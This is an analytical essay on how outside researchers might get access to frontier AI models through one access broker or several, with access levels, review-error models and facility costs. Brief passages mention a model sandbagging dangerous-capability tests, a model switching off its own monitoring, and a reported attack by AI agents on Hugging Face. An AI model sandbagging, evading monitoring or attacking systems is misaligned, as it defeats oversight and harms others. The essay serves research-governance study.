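# One Access Broker or Several: How Outside Researchers Should Reach Frontier AI Models

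## What an access broker does, and who grants access now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and keep their strongest models closed. Customers send text through a chat product or a programming interface and get text back, while the model stays on the developer's servers. AI safety researchers study whether such models can do dangerous things, whether they behave as their developers intend, and whether their safeguards hold. Developers do much of this work themselves. Researchers at universities, non-profits and government institutes want to do it too, partly because a company testing its own product under commercial pressure will miss things.

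An access broker would stand between outside researchers and the developer of a frontier AI model. It would vet the researchers, arrange secure access to the model, and negotiate the terms with the developer. If brokers are to handle a large share of outside research, somebody has to decide whether there should be one or several. That depends on what a broker has to do and what it would replace.

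### Why a chat window is not enough

A researcher with an ordinary account tests the model together with the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate filters that block some prompts and answers. So when a model declines to explain how to attack a power grid, the researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards worked. Rate limits may also prevent the researcher from running enough queries for statistically reliable results. And ordinary users get access only after the model is released, too late for the researcher's findings to affect the release decision.

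Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make these points in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and sort the better alternatives into three access levels. They had tests for dangerous capabilities in mind, a narrower field than safety research as a whole, but the methods overlap enough for the levels to be useful generally.

Access Level 1 is black-box access. The researcher still sees only the model's inputs and outputs but, unlike the public, can use pre-release versions, work with filters switched off, read the raw chain of thought (the working that the model writes out before it answers), and use a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. Researchers can then test the upper limit of the model's abilities, for example by giving the helpful-only version a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes.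 However, they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and black-box methods have a poor record at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on some behaviour.

Grey-box access, or Access Level 2, also lets the researcher fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and read log-probabilities, which give the likelihood of each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Suppose a model, asked a yes-or-no question about whether it would switch off its own monitoring, answers "yes" once in 10,000 tries. With outputs alone, the chance of seeing at least one "yes" in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, so the researcher needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. With log-probabilities, the researcher can read the 0.0001 probability from a single query. The reduction in queries is smaller for long answers, which can be worded in countless ways.

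Access Level 3 is white-box access. Researchers can see the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) and its gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output), and they can retrain the model towards a goal they choose. They could use this access to study sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Deliberate and genuine failures may look identical in the text alone, so a researcher could record activations while the model fails on instruction and while it fails for lack of ability, train a simple classifier called a probe to tell the two apart, and then run the probe during a real evaluation.

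In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. That may already be out of date. In November OpenAI said that Goodfire, a company specialising in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), would analyse its models' internals. The blogger thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, since the main audience for the findings is OpenAI's own staff. Still, it suggests that a developer will give outsiders this level of access when it wants to.

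The levels also set what information researchers get and how long they have access. Even the lowest level includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and at least 20 business days of access, a figure taken from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, outside evaluators have had less time; those who tested two Claude models in 2025 got about a week.

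The scale does not rank access by danger. A helpful-only model counts as black-box access, yet a malicious evaluator could use it to help plan a cyberattack. Log-probabilities are one level deeper, and a main worry about them is commercial, because they can reveal details such as the model's size. Whoever decides on access has to weigh both kinds of harm.

### One application, four tasks

In a hypothetical case, three university researchers want to run the sandbagging study on an unreleased model and ask for eight weeks of access to its activations.

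The broker first checks whether the team or its project is too dangerous to admit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, lists seven risks that the broker can check for: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. Theft and reconstruction matter for this team because activations make a model easier to reverse-engineer. Accidental exposure and credential compromise would matter even if all three researchers were entirely honest. Access persistence, where an account still works after the project has ended, is probably the easiest risk to mishandle.

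A project can pass the hazard check and still not be worth doing, so the broker also runs a merit review to judge whether the study justifies the access requested. The broker considers whether a model with openly published weights would answer the question just as well, whether grey-box access would be enough, and whether the same eight weeks of computing and staff time could go to something better. Competent reviewers will disagree about these questions far more than about whether someone's laptop is secure, because the answers depend partly on which research they think is promising.

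The broker might then provide access through an interface that returns activations while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the developer's servers. It might instead use a supervised room at the developer's offices, with temporary accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. It could also use secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that let two parties work together without revealing their secrets to each other. Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy tools of this kind still need to become more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves require everyone to be online at once.

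The last task is to negotiate with the developer over which version of the model the team gets, which employees it may question, what it may publish, and who decides on redactions. Developers have real secrets to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks in which one proposed safeguard would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would be awkward for an evaluator, but it could severely hamper a broker if it covered the broker's own staff, because a broker has to deal with several developers at once.

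These tasks need not come in this order. A broker could agree standing terms with a developer in advance, so that each new project needs little more than a form. But unless a law or contract binds the developer, it can still turn away a team that the broker has approved, even after everyone has done the work.

### Who decides now

At present the developer does most of this itself, and it is also the party that the research might embarrass.

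The simplest route is a programme that the developer runs. Researcher-access programmes offer free or subsidised use of the ordinary interface, and trusted-access programmes relax certain safeguards for users the developer has vetted. Company staff set the criteria and choose applicants. Developers also invite particular organisations to test models under confidentiality and publication terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses such terms.

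Government institutes have their own access to frontier models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set up voluntary testing agreements with developers before the US government refocused it on national security in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safeguard classifiers, with details of how the safeguards work, so that government testers could look for weaknesses. This access is fairly deep, but the institutes use it for their own testing, so university teams don't benefit from it directly.

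The newest route is a bilateral deal between an AI company and an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators nearly the access an employee has. Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture's AI business Faculty, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October it added METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and reported early talks with others, including Hugging Face, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

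Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it has a narrow brief and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

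OpenAI followed on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary by organization. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying four months. Several safety researchers told NPR that this fell well short of the September promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

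These assessors use their access for their own investigations and do not pass it on, so none of them is a broker. METR comes closest to working across the industry. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let it test the company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each participant, the participants approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then published a joint account. So competing developers can accept the same outside body, at least for one exercise and with control over what non-public information it discloses. They would be taking a much bigger step if they regularly admitted researchers they didn't know on that body's recommendation. Evidence on how well one broker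 or several would handle such admissions has to come largely from other fields, such as library purchasing and research ethics, where intermediaries have a longer record.

The present routes to access follow no common rule. Hurel and colleagues found no authoritative or widely accepted framework that links types of evaluation to the access they need and the risks they carry, and they call access levels "non-standardised". Policies vary widely between companies, and some allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. In effect, developers decide each request case by case. Google supported the RUSI project and staff from frontier developers joined its workshops, so this criticism does not come only from people who lack access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly of their own schemes that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

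Even the definitions of the access levels differ between sources. The RUSI report borrows the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but moves raw chains of thought and system prompts from Level 1 to Level 2. It also includes the model's weights in Level 3, whereas the original Level 3 requires activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), and the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Two organisations could therefore sign an agreement for "AL1" (Level 1) access and discover afterwards that they had meant different things.

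This is uncomfortable for the evaluators, who negotiate with the companies they assess and have no set rules to cite. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the relationship lopsided. The three university researchers are in a worse position, because they have to find out whom to ask at each developer, and no developer has to explain a refusal.

### One gate or several

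In a single-broker design, every application goes through one broker, whose refusal is final. In a plural-broker design, several brokers can each admit a project, so a team that one turns down can try another.

The number of brokers that could independently approve a given request matters more than the number that exist. If four brokers exist but each handles a different field, such as biology or cybersecurity, each applicant still has only one chance of approval. The same is true if the four agree to honour one another's refusals, or if a developer will deal with only one of them. By this test, the present arrangement is a hybrid. A researcher whom Anthropic refuses can still ask OpenAI, which helps if the question is about frontier models in general but not if it is about Claude.

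Brokers could compete for researchers, for developers' cooperation or for funders. Researchers will favour short forms, quick decisions and a good chance of approval. Developers will favour brokers that have tight security and ask for little. Evaluators are already in a similar position, because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Funders will want to see results, and may want particular ones.

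These pressures can conflict. A broker that pleases researchers by admitting them generously may find developers less willing to grant access. One pressure can also exist without the others. If a funder gave three brokers fixed ten-year budgets and a law required developers to deal with all three, the brokers would compete only for researchers. Who would pay is an open question even for embedded assessors. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, while METR says it takes no funding from AI companies.

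Supporters of a single broker can argue that a dangerous applicant would have one chance to be approved by mistake instead of several, and that the field would pay for only one set of secure facilities. They can also argue that a body representing all outside researchers could bargain harder with developers, and that everyone would work to the same standard, so applicants couldn't turn to a laxer reviewer.

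One argument for having several brokers is that reviewers make mistakes. A second broker can approve a good project that the first misjudged, and brokers with different preferences will approve different kinds of research. Competition might also keep them prompt and courteous. If one loses its funding, suffers a security breach or grows too close to the developers, the others can carry on. Relying on one broker also raises concerns about concentrated power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, voiced this worry in September 2026, when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities.

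## How the number of gates changes who gets in

A broker can wrongly refuse a project that should have had access or wrongly admit one that should not. Adding brokers makes wrongful refusals rarer and wrongful admissions more common. The size of both effects depends on how often reviewers make mistakes and whether they make the same ones.

### Any one reviewer, or every reviewer

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1985 discussion paper by the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (later published in the *American Economic Review*, 1986), models two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another.

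Suppose two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability *p*. A hierarchy, which requires both to approve, accepts the project with probability *p*². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, because the second reviewer can approve it if the first refuses. This is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), whether the project is good or bad. So if reviewers apply the same standards in both systems, the hierarchy wrongly refuses more projects and the polyarchy wrongly admits more.

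A design with several brokers is a polyarchy, because a team needs approval from only one of them. A single broker with one reviewer has one gate, but it becomes a hierarchy if a security officer, a scientific panel and a director can each reject an application. In either design, a developer that keeps the right to refuse approved teams adds another gate.

The polyarchy formula extends to any number of gates. A project fails at all *n* independent gates with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one admits it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

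In an invented example, 980 of 1,000 applications are sound and 20 are hazardous. One gate admits a sound project with probability 0.7 and a hazardous one with probability 0.05, so it lets in 686 sound projects and 1 hazardous one. If there are three such gates and every refused team tries the next, a sound project gets in with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and a hazardous one with probability 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143. The three gates together therefore let in about 954 sound projects and 2.9 hazardous ones.

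Three reviewers could also work under other rules. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their analysis to any number of reviewers and any required number of approvals, and counted the cost of the reviews. Their formulas give these averages for the example:

| Rule | Sound projects admitted (of 980) | Hazardous projects admitted (of 20) | Reviews needed |
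| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 686 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| All three must approve, in sequence | 336 | 0.0025 | 2,167 |
| Two of three must approve, all reviewing | 768 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Any one of three can approve, in sequence | 954 | 2.9 | 1,419 |

The majority panel makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the lone reviewer, but it requires three times as much reviewing. A single broker could run such a panel, so the weakness of a lone reviewer is not in itself an argument for several brokers.

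The first few extra gates bring most of the benefit. A second gate lets in 206 more sound projects, and a third adds only 62. Each also lets in nearly one more hazardous project. With ten gates, almost every sound project gets in, along with eight of the 20 hazardous ones.

Later gates also receive a worse mix of applications, as Sah and Stiglitz point out. In the example, 2% of the original applications are hazardous, compared with 6% of those refused by one gate and 17% of those refused by two. A broker that knows an application's history can examine the team's security more closely. But if it treats every earlier refusal as damning, the applicant no longer gets a real second chance.

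The 954 figure also depends on refused researchers continuing to apply. If only half of the sound teams reapply after each refusal, while the hazardous ones always do, three gates admit about 804 sound projects and still admit 2.9 hazardous ones. An easy way to reapply would therefore matter a good deal in a system with several brokers.

Second chances may be worth most to unusual research. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, conjectures that reviewers are especially likely to reject very good projects when the ideas are unfamiliar. He notes that almost all the major office-equipment companies saw little market for photocopying, with Xerox the exception. His other example is Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two economics journals rejected. Sah uses this case to argue against having only one journal,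 but one of those two journals later accepted the paper, so the case supports a right of appeal at least as well.

### One hazard check, several merit reviews

So far each gate has combined the hazard check and the merit review in a single decision. Only the merit review needs several independent decisions, so that good research rejected at one gate can still be accepted at another.

Suppose every application goes through one shared hazard check, and those that pass can then apply to three separate merit reviews. The hazard check passes 95% of sound projects and 5% of hazardous ones. For a single gate to admit 70% of sound projects overall, as before, its merit review must pass about 73.7% of those that clear the hazard check, since 0.95 × 0.737 ≈ 0.7.

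The shared hazard check wrongly stops 49 sound projects and passes 931. Each of these has a 1 − 0.263³ = 0.982 chance of being approved by at least one of three merit reviews, so about 914 get in. That is 228 more than with a single gate, or 85% of the increase from three entirely separate gates. About one hazardous project still gets in, as with a single gate, because each project goes through the hazard check only once.

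This result assumes that only the hazard check stops hazardous projects, and that a dangerous team with a well-written proposal will eventually pass merit review. If merit reviewers had been turning away some dangerous teams by luck, extra merit reviews would give those teams more chances. For instance, if merit reviewers passed hazardous and sound projects at the same rate, and a single gate still admitted one hazardous project overall, three merit reviews would raise that to about 1.3, still well below 2.9.

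Merit and hazard may be hard to judge separately. Whether a team needs a helpful-only model is partly a scientific question, but giving the team that model creates much of the danger. The hazard reviewers would need to know exactly which access the merit reviewers might approve, and to check the project again if that access changed.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently. If the three brokers instead reach one common verdict on a fraction *c* of applications and decide independently on the rest, the correlation between any two brokers' verdicts is *c*, and the chance of admission is *cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)³). At *c* = 0.5, three full gates admit about 820 sound projects and 1.9 hazardous ones. At *c* = 1, they admit 686 and 1, the same as a single broker.

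Hiring offers some evidence of how large this effect can be. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. They recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average, so ten independent decisions at that rate would reject only about 0.016% of people every time. The comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others. In a simulation from the paper, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

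The different employers judged applicants on much the same evidence. Applicants played online games, most of them common to every position, and pymetrics could reuse their results for 330 days. Some employers used the same model. Three brokers that relied on one shared file and the same few referees would have a similar problem. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. So separate organisations can give applicants a second chance, although brokers would probably have fewer qualified reviewers to draw on than large employers do.

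One organisation can also give projects a second chance. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a single system combining several different algorithms can do at least as well as those algorithms used separately, though they are unsure whether building one is practical. The equivalent for access would be a single broker with three merit panels, any of which could admit a project. In principle this would match three brokers exactly, but the panels would share a director, a budget and probably a hiring policy, so their judgements might become more alike over time.

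Correlation is less of a problem for the hazard check, because extra brokers add no hazardous admissions if a forged reference fools either all of them or none. An applicant who learns from each refusal is more worrying. The chance of approval rises with every attempt, so three gates could admit more than 2.9 hazardous projects.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful and well-meaning brokers can together admit too many dangerous projects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each relies on an honest estimate of whether acting would do good. The most optimistic member then decides for all. In one example, twenty countries consider cooling the planet by spraying aerosols, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

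The mathematics is the same as for a polyarchy. Suppose the step would do harm, with a true value of −1. No agent is selfish or biased towards action, but each agent's estimate has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. One agent wrongly judges the step worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

For access brokers, the curse mainly concerns hazards. If one broker admits a team that steals a model, people far outside its programme may suffer. But an approved project that turns out to be dull mostly wastes the broker's own resources, which seems acceptable in order to keep unconventional research going.

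Each broker could respond by becoming stricter. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far each agent should raise its threshold as the group grows, and Sah and Stiglitz also find that reviewers in a polyarchy should be more conservative. In the access example, suppose each gate scores projects with a bell-curve error and admits those above a cut-off. If three gates raised their cut-offs until they admitted only one hazardous project between them, each would approve about 52% of the sound projects it saw, but together they would admit roughly 870 of them, against 686 for the single gate. So several brokers can be safer than they first appear, provided that all of them raise their standards and their errors are independent. Each broker would have to know how many others there were and trust them to be equally strict.

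A rule of deference is less demanding because brokers may keep their own opinions as long as they leave the decision to an agreed person or institution. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest member of a group decide would remove the bias towards action, though they don't recommend it. The shared hazard check is a more sensible version. It works well when the reviewer is competent and every broker complies. It doesn't help with a broker in another country that ignores the rule, and a biased reviewer would bias the decisions of every broker that follows it.

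A majority vote protects better against one reviewer's mistakes. If three independent hazard reviewers vote, each with the error rates given earlier, they wrongly stop about 7 sound projects and admit 0.15 hazardous ones, compared with 49 and 1 for a single reviewer. After three separate merit reviews, about 955 sound projects get in. This is slightly more than three fully separate brokers admit, and only about one-twentieth as many hazardous projects get in.

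Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains the improvement from voting. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than one voter and becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes independence as perhaps the hardest of the theorem's assumptions to relax, and notes that adding much less competent voters can make a group worse. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) observes that there is little point in adding voters when votes are highly correlated. Three people who read the same forged documents may all be fooled, so 0.15 is optimistic. Voting also takes time and requires brokers to share confidential research plans, so it is better suited to a few serious or disputed cases than to every form.

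One objection is that many advances in history came from people who acted against the opinion of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

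That reply matters here because developers are already quite cautious. If a developer can veto any project, a lenient broker cannot admit a dangerous team alone, and the opposite danger, that sound projects are blocked, becomes more serious. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. In the example, requiring three brokers and a developer all to agree would stop nearly every hazardous project, but also most of the sound ones.

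### How bad is a hazardous admission?

Choosing between the designs means judging how many sound projects one would give up to prevent a hazardous admission. Sah offers a simple way to set the approval rule, which is to require the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth admitting on average.

With three reviewers in the example, about 185 sound projects and 2.7 hazardous ones get exactly one approval. Admitting that group is worthwhile if a hazardous admission does less harm than losing 68 sound projects. Above that level, a majority rule is better, and once the harm equals losing about 3,000 sound projects, unanimity is the best of the three rules. Three separate gates, where one approval is enough, are better than a single reviewer as long as a hazardous admission does less harm than losing about 145 sound projects. These comparisons leave out the cost of reviews.

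Nobody knows the true ratio, and it must vary widely between projects. A team that wants to run extra queries on a released model could do limited damage, so it seems reasonable to let any one of several brokers approve it. If a team could take the weights of a frontier model, losing 68 studies may seem a small loss by comparison.

The mix of applicants matters too. If 100 of the 1,000 applications were hazardous instead of 20, the limit of 68 would fall to about 13. But this calculation assumes that reviewers' standards stay fixed. Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers adjust their standards, in a case where a good project gained as much as a bad one lost. The polyarchy then did better when fewer than half the projects were good.

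With a shared hazard check, the exact ratio matters much less. Adding merit reviewers after that check raises sound admissions from 686 to about 914 with little or no extra hazard. If the two checks can be kept reasonably separate, this arrangement seems a better starting point than one broker for everything or three complete brokers.

All these gains require enough places for the extra projects. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when the number of job openings is fixed, using more varied hiring algorithms changes who gets hired but not how many people do. If developers and brokers together can support only 686 projects, extra merit reviews will change which 686 teams get access, and may improve the selection, but they won't increase the number.

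## The cost of secure access facilities

The number of teams that get access depends partly on how much each place costs. Having several brokers would give good projects a second chance, but if each broker had to build its own secure facility, the extra facilities would use up money that could have paid for more projects.

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve the whole demand more cheaply than several could. Formally, its costs are subadditive, meaning that *C*(*q*), the cost of supplying *q* units, is less than *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂) + … for every way of splitting *q* into smaller amounts. Water mains are an example, since a rival would have to dig up the same street to lay a second pipe. The definition covers only cost, so a natural monopolist may still overcharge or do the work badly.

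### One facility or four

A secure facility needs guarded premises, hardened computers, security-cleared staff and constant monitoring, and the cost of these hardly depends on how many projects it hosts. Each project adds costs of its own, such as vetting the team, setting up accounts, supervising visits and checking what the researchers take away.

In a hypothetical example, a facility costs $20 million a year to keep open, plus $50,000 per project. A single facility running 200 projects costs $30 million in total, or $150,000 per project. Splitting the same projects among four facilities raises the total to $90 million, or $450,000 per project. If the single facility had room, the extra $60 million would pay for another 1,200 projects there.

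If *k* facilities serve *n* projects, the cost per project is $50,000 + $20,000,000 × *k*/*n*. The gap between one facility and four therefore narrows as the number of projects grows or fixed costs fall. With 2,000 projects, one facility would cost $60,000 per project and four would cost $90,000. The costs would be the same with 200 projects and a fixed cost of $2 million per facility.

One facility is always cheapest on this formula, but the formula ignores crowding, travel and specialised equipment. With 200 projects, each extra facility adds $100,000 to the average cost, so it is worthwhile only if it saves teams more than that per project. If delays at a crowded single site cost each team $150,000 in wages and wasted work, the total is $300,000 per project, compared with $250,000 at two uncrowded sites. Delay is especially harmful to tests of unreleased models, because the results are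 much less useful once the model is released.

Crowding may only mean that the site needs more rooms, and teams wait less when rooms share a queue. Suppose there are four rooms, each occupied 80% of the time, and projects arrive at random and last eight weeks on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is 32 weeks if each room has its own queue and about six weeks if all four share one. Four brokers could get the same benefit by booking their rooms through a joint system.

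Travel costs alone would rarely justify a second site. Sending three researchers away from home for eight weeks, at $250 a night each, costs $42,000 in total. Visas could matter more, because a researcher who cannot enter the country cannot use the facility. Another possibility is a network of small sites, like the American federal research data centers for confidential government records.

Specialised needs can make a single site more expensive than two. A biology team may want a laboratory, while a cybersecurity team may want an isolated network to attack. If a site that housed both safely cost $45 million a year and two specialised sites cost $20 million each, splitting the work would save $5 million a year, and costs would no longer be subadditive.

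Developers' worries about one another could have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several AI companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. A developer might therefore insist on its own rooms, computers and staff within a shared facility. Suppose the $20 million consists of $5 million for the common building and $3 million for each of five developers' sections. Four facilities that divided the developers among them would then cost $35 million a year to keep open instead of $80 million, and the average project would cost $225,000. But a team that wanted to study Claude could again apply to only one facility.

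### Which access needs costly protection

The fixed cost depends heavily on whom the facility has to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker. Level 2 consists mainly of ordinary good practice, thoroughly applied. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state-backed hackers, and Level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

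Each level adds to the measures of the one below. At Level 3, data centres are locked or guarded at all times, staff search the premises for hidden devices, and several people must authorise sensitive actions. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. At Level 5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network and nobody works near them unsupervised. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at Level 3 to four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5.

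The top levels are hard to price because experts disagree about what they require. Among the 32 people RAND interviewed, some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that Level 5 was not yet achievable. But according to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers could build Level 5 facilities today with proven technologies, at least if the facilities only run finished models.

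*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what Level 5 might involve. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Any computer with direct access to the weights, including those used for fine-tuning and interpretability work, must sit in a "weight enclave", a sealed part of the network that occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Remote offices can connect to the wider secure network over encrypted links, so researchers in several cities could share one enclave. However, staff would have to test and sign every new version of a team's analysis code, so researchers who revise their code daily could face delays even if there were plenty of desks.

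Security is another reason to build few facilities. From Level 2 upwards, RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. If four brokers each held a copy of each of five developers' models, there would be 20 extra copies to protect. A single broker would add five, or none if it reached the models through the developers' own systems.

However, most projects do not need the weights. Hurel and colleagues use an Access–Risk Matrix to compare the dangers of different kinds of access. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and a medium rating means the access helps but is not the main route. Weaponisation here means using the model to cause harm in the real world.

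| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
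| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate write access, which lets a researcher change the model, as the riskiest kind overall. They describe their ratings as indicative, and the ratings measure risk, not the cost of reducing it. Queries score high for safety bypass, for example, but a guarded room would do little to stop someone finding a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Time limits and disclosure rules are cheaper and address that risk more directly.

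The natural-monopoly argument is weak for query access. If a broker needed only $400,000 a year for identity checks, accounts and monitoring, each of 200 projects would cost $52,000 with one broker and $58,000 with four. The brokers would still have to tell developers who was behind each account. Otherwise someone could register with all four and send four times the permitted number of queries, perhaps to train a copy of the model on its answers.

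The argument is stronger for projects that read or change a model's internals, particularly because there may be few of them. Suppose only 20 of the 200 projects need the $20 million facility. Each of those 20 projects would then cost $1.05 million with one facility and $4.05 million with four. At those prices, even one facility needs a good justification, and duplicating it looks very hard to defend.

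Better interfaces could move some projects out of the expensive category. Reading internals has a high theft rating because someone could copy the weights, but a researcher who receives only activations through a restricted interface never handles the weights. Such interfaces may be necessary anyway. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to the weights to the "low tens" of people, and 20 teams of three would exceed that. Others thought such a tight limit was unnecessary or unworkable, but RAND notes that restricted interfaces would ease the trade-off.

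Query access can also be expensive if the model is very heavily secured. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the whole secure network is cut off from the internet, and the model runs inside an enclave even when it is only answering prompts. To query a model protected this way, such as one a developer uses only for its own research, a researcher might have to visit a secure site.

### Sharing a facility between brokers

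Even where one facility is much cheaper than four, it does not follow that one organisation should choose the research. Reading a proposal needs no vault. Suppose the facility costs $20 million as before, and each broker spends another $1 million a year on choosing projects. With 200 projects, the cost of each is:

| Arrangement | Cost per project |
| --- | --- |
| One broker with one facility | $155,000 |
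| Four brokers sharing one facility | $170,000 |
| Four brokers with a facility each | $470,000 |

Several independent merit reviews would add about 10% to the cost if the brokers shared a facility, and would triple it if they did not. The facility's operator already has to check everyone who comes in, so a shared hazard check would fit naturally there.

Electricity works similarly in many countries, where rival companies sell power over the same wires. Hjelmfelt's *Retail Competition in the Electric Utility Industry* lists other forms of competition, including duplicate lines, rivalry at the edges of neighbouring territories, and competition from other fuels such as natural gas. For AI research, the closest equivalent to another fuel is a model with openly published weights. Researchers who can answer their question with such a model don't need the facility, which limits how badly its operator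 can treat them.

An operator that also chose or carried out research would be tempted to give its own projects the best slots. The simplest protection is to bar it from doing either. If that is impractical, it could publish its queue and charge every broker the same price.

Charging every broker the same price can still be unfair. If four brokers each paid a $5 million subscription, one with 100 projects would pay $50,000 per project and one with ten would pay $500,000, so small brokers might not last long. Charging every project the average cost of $150,000 would be fairer, but would exclude a study worth $100,000 even though hosting it adds only $50,000 to the total cost. It would be better for funders or developers to cover the fixed cost and for projects to pay only the costs they add, provided someone is willing to put up $20 million a year on those terms.

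### Competing to run the facility

A sole operator need not be free to set its own price. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a natural monopoly does not in itself make government price regulation necessary, because companies could compete for the right to be the only supplier. The economist Paul Joskow, in a speech described by Econlib, summed this up as competition for the market rather than within it.

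A funder could specify the security level, the number of places and the maximum waiting time, then award a fixed-term contract, or franchise, to whoever offered the lowest price per project. If several bidders had the costs in the example, a bid of $300,000 would lose to one of $200,000, and competition would push the price towards $150,000. This requires enough qualified bidders who don't collude, and developers willing to work with the winner.

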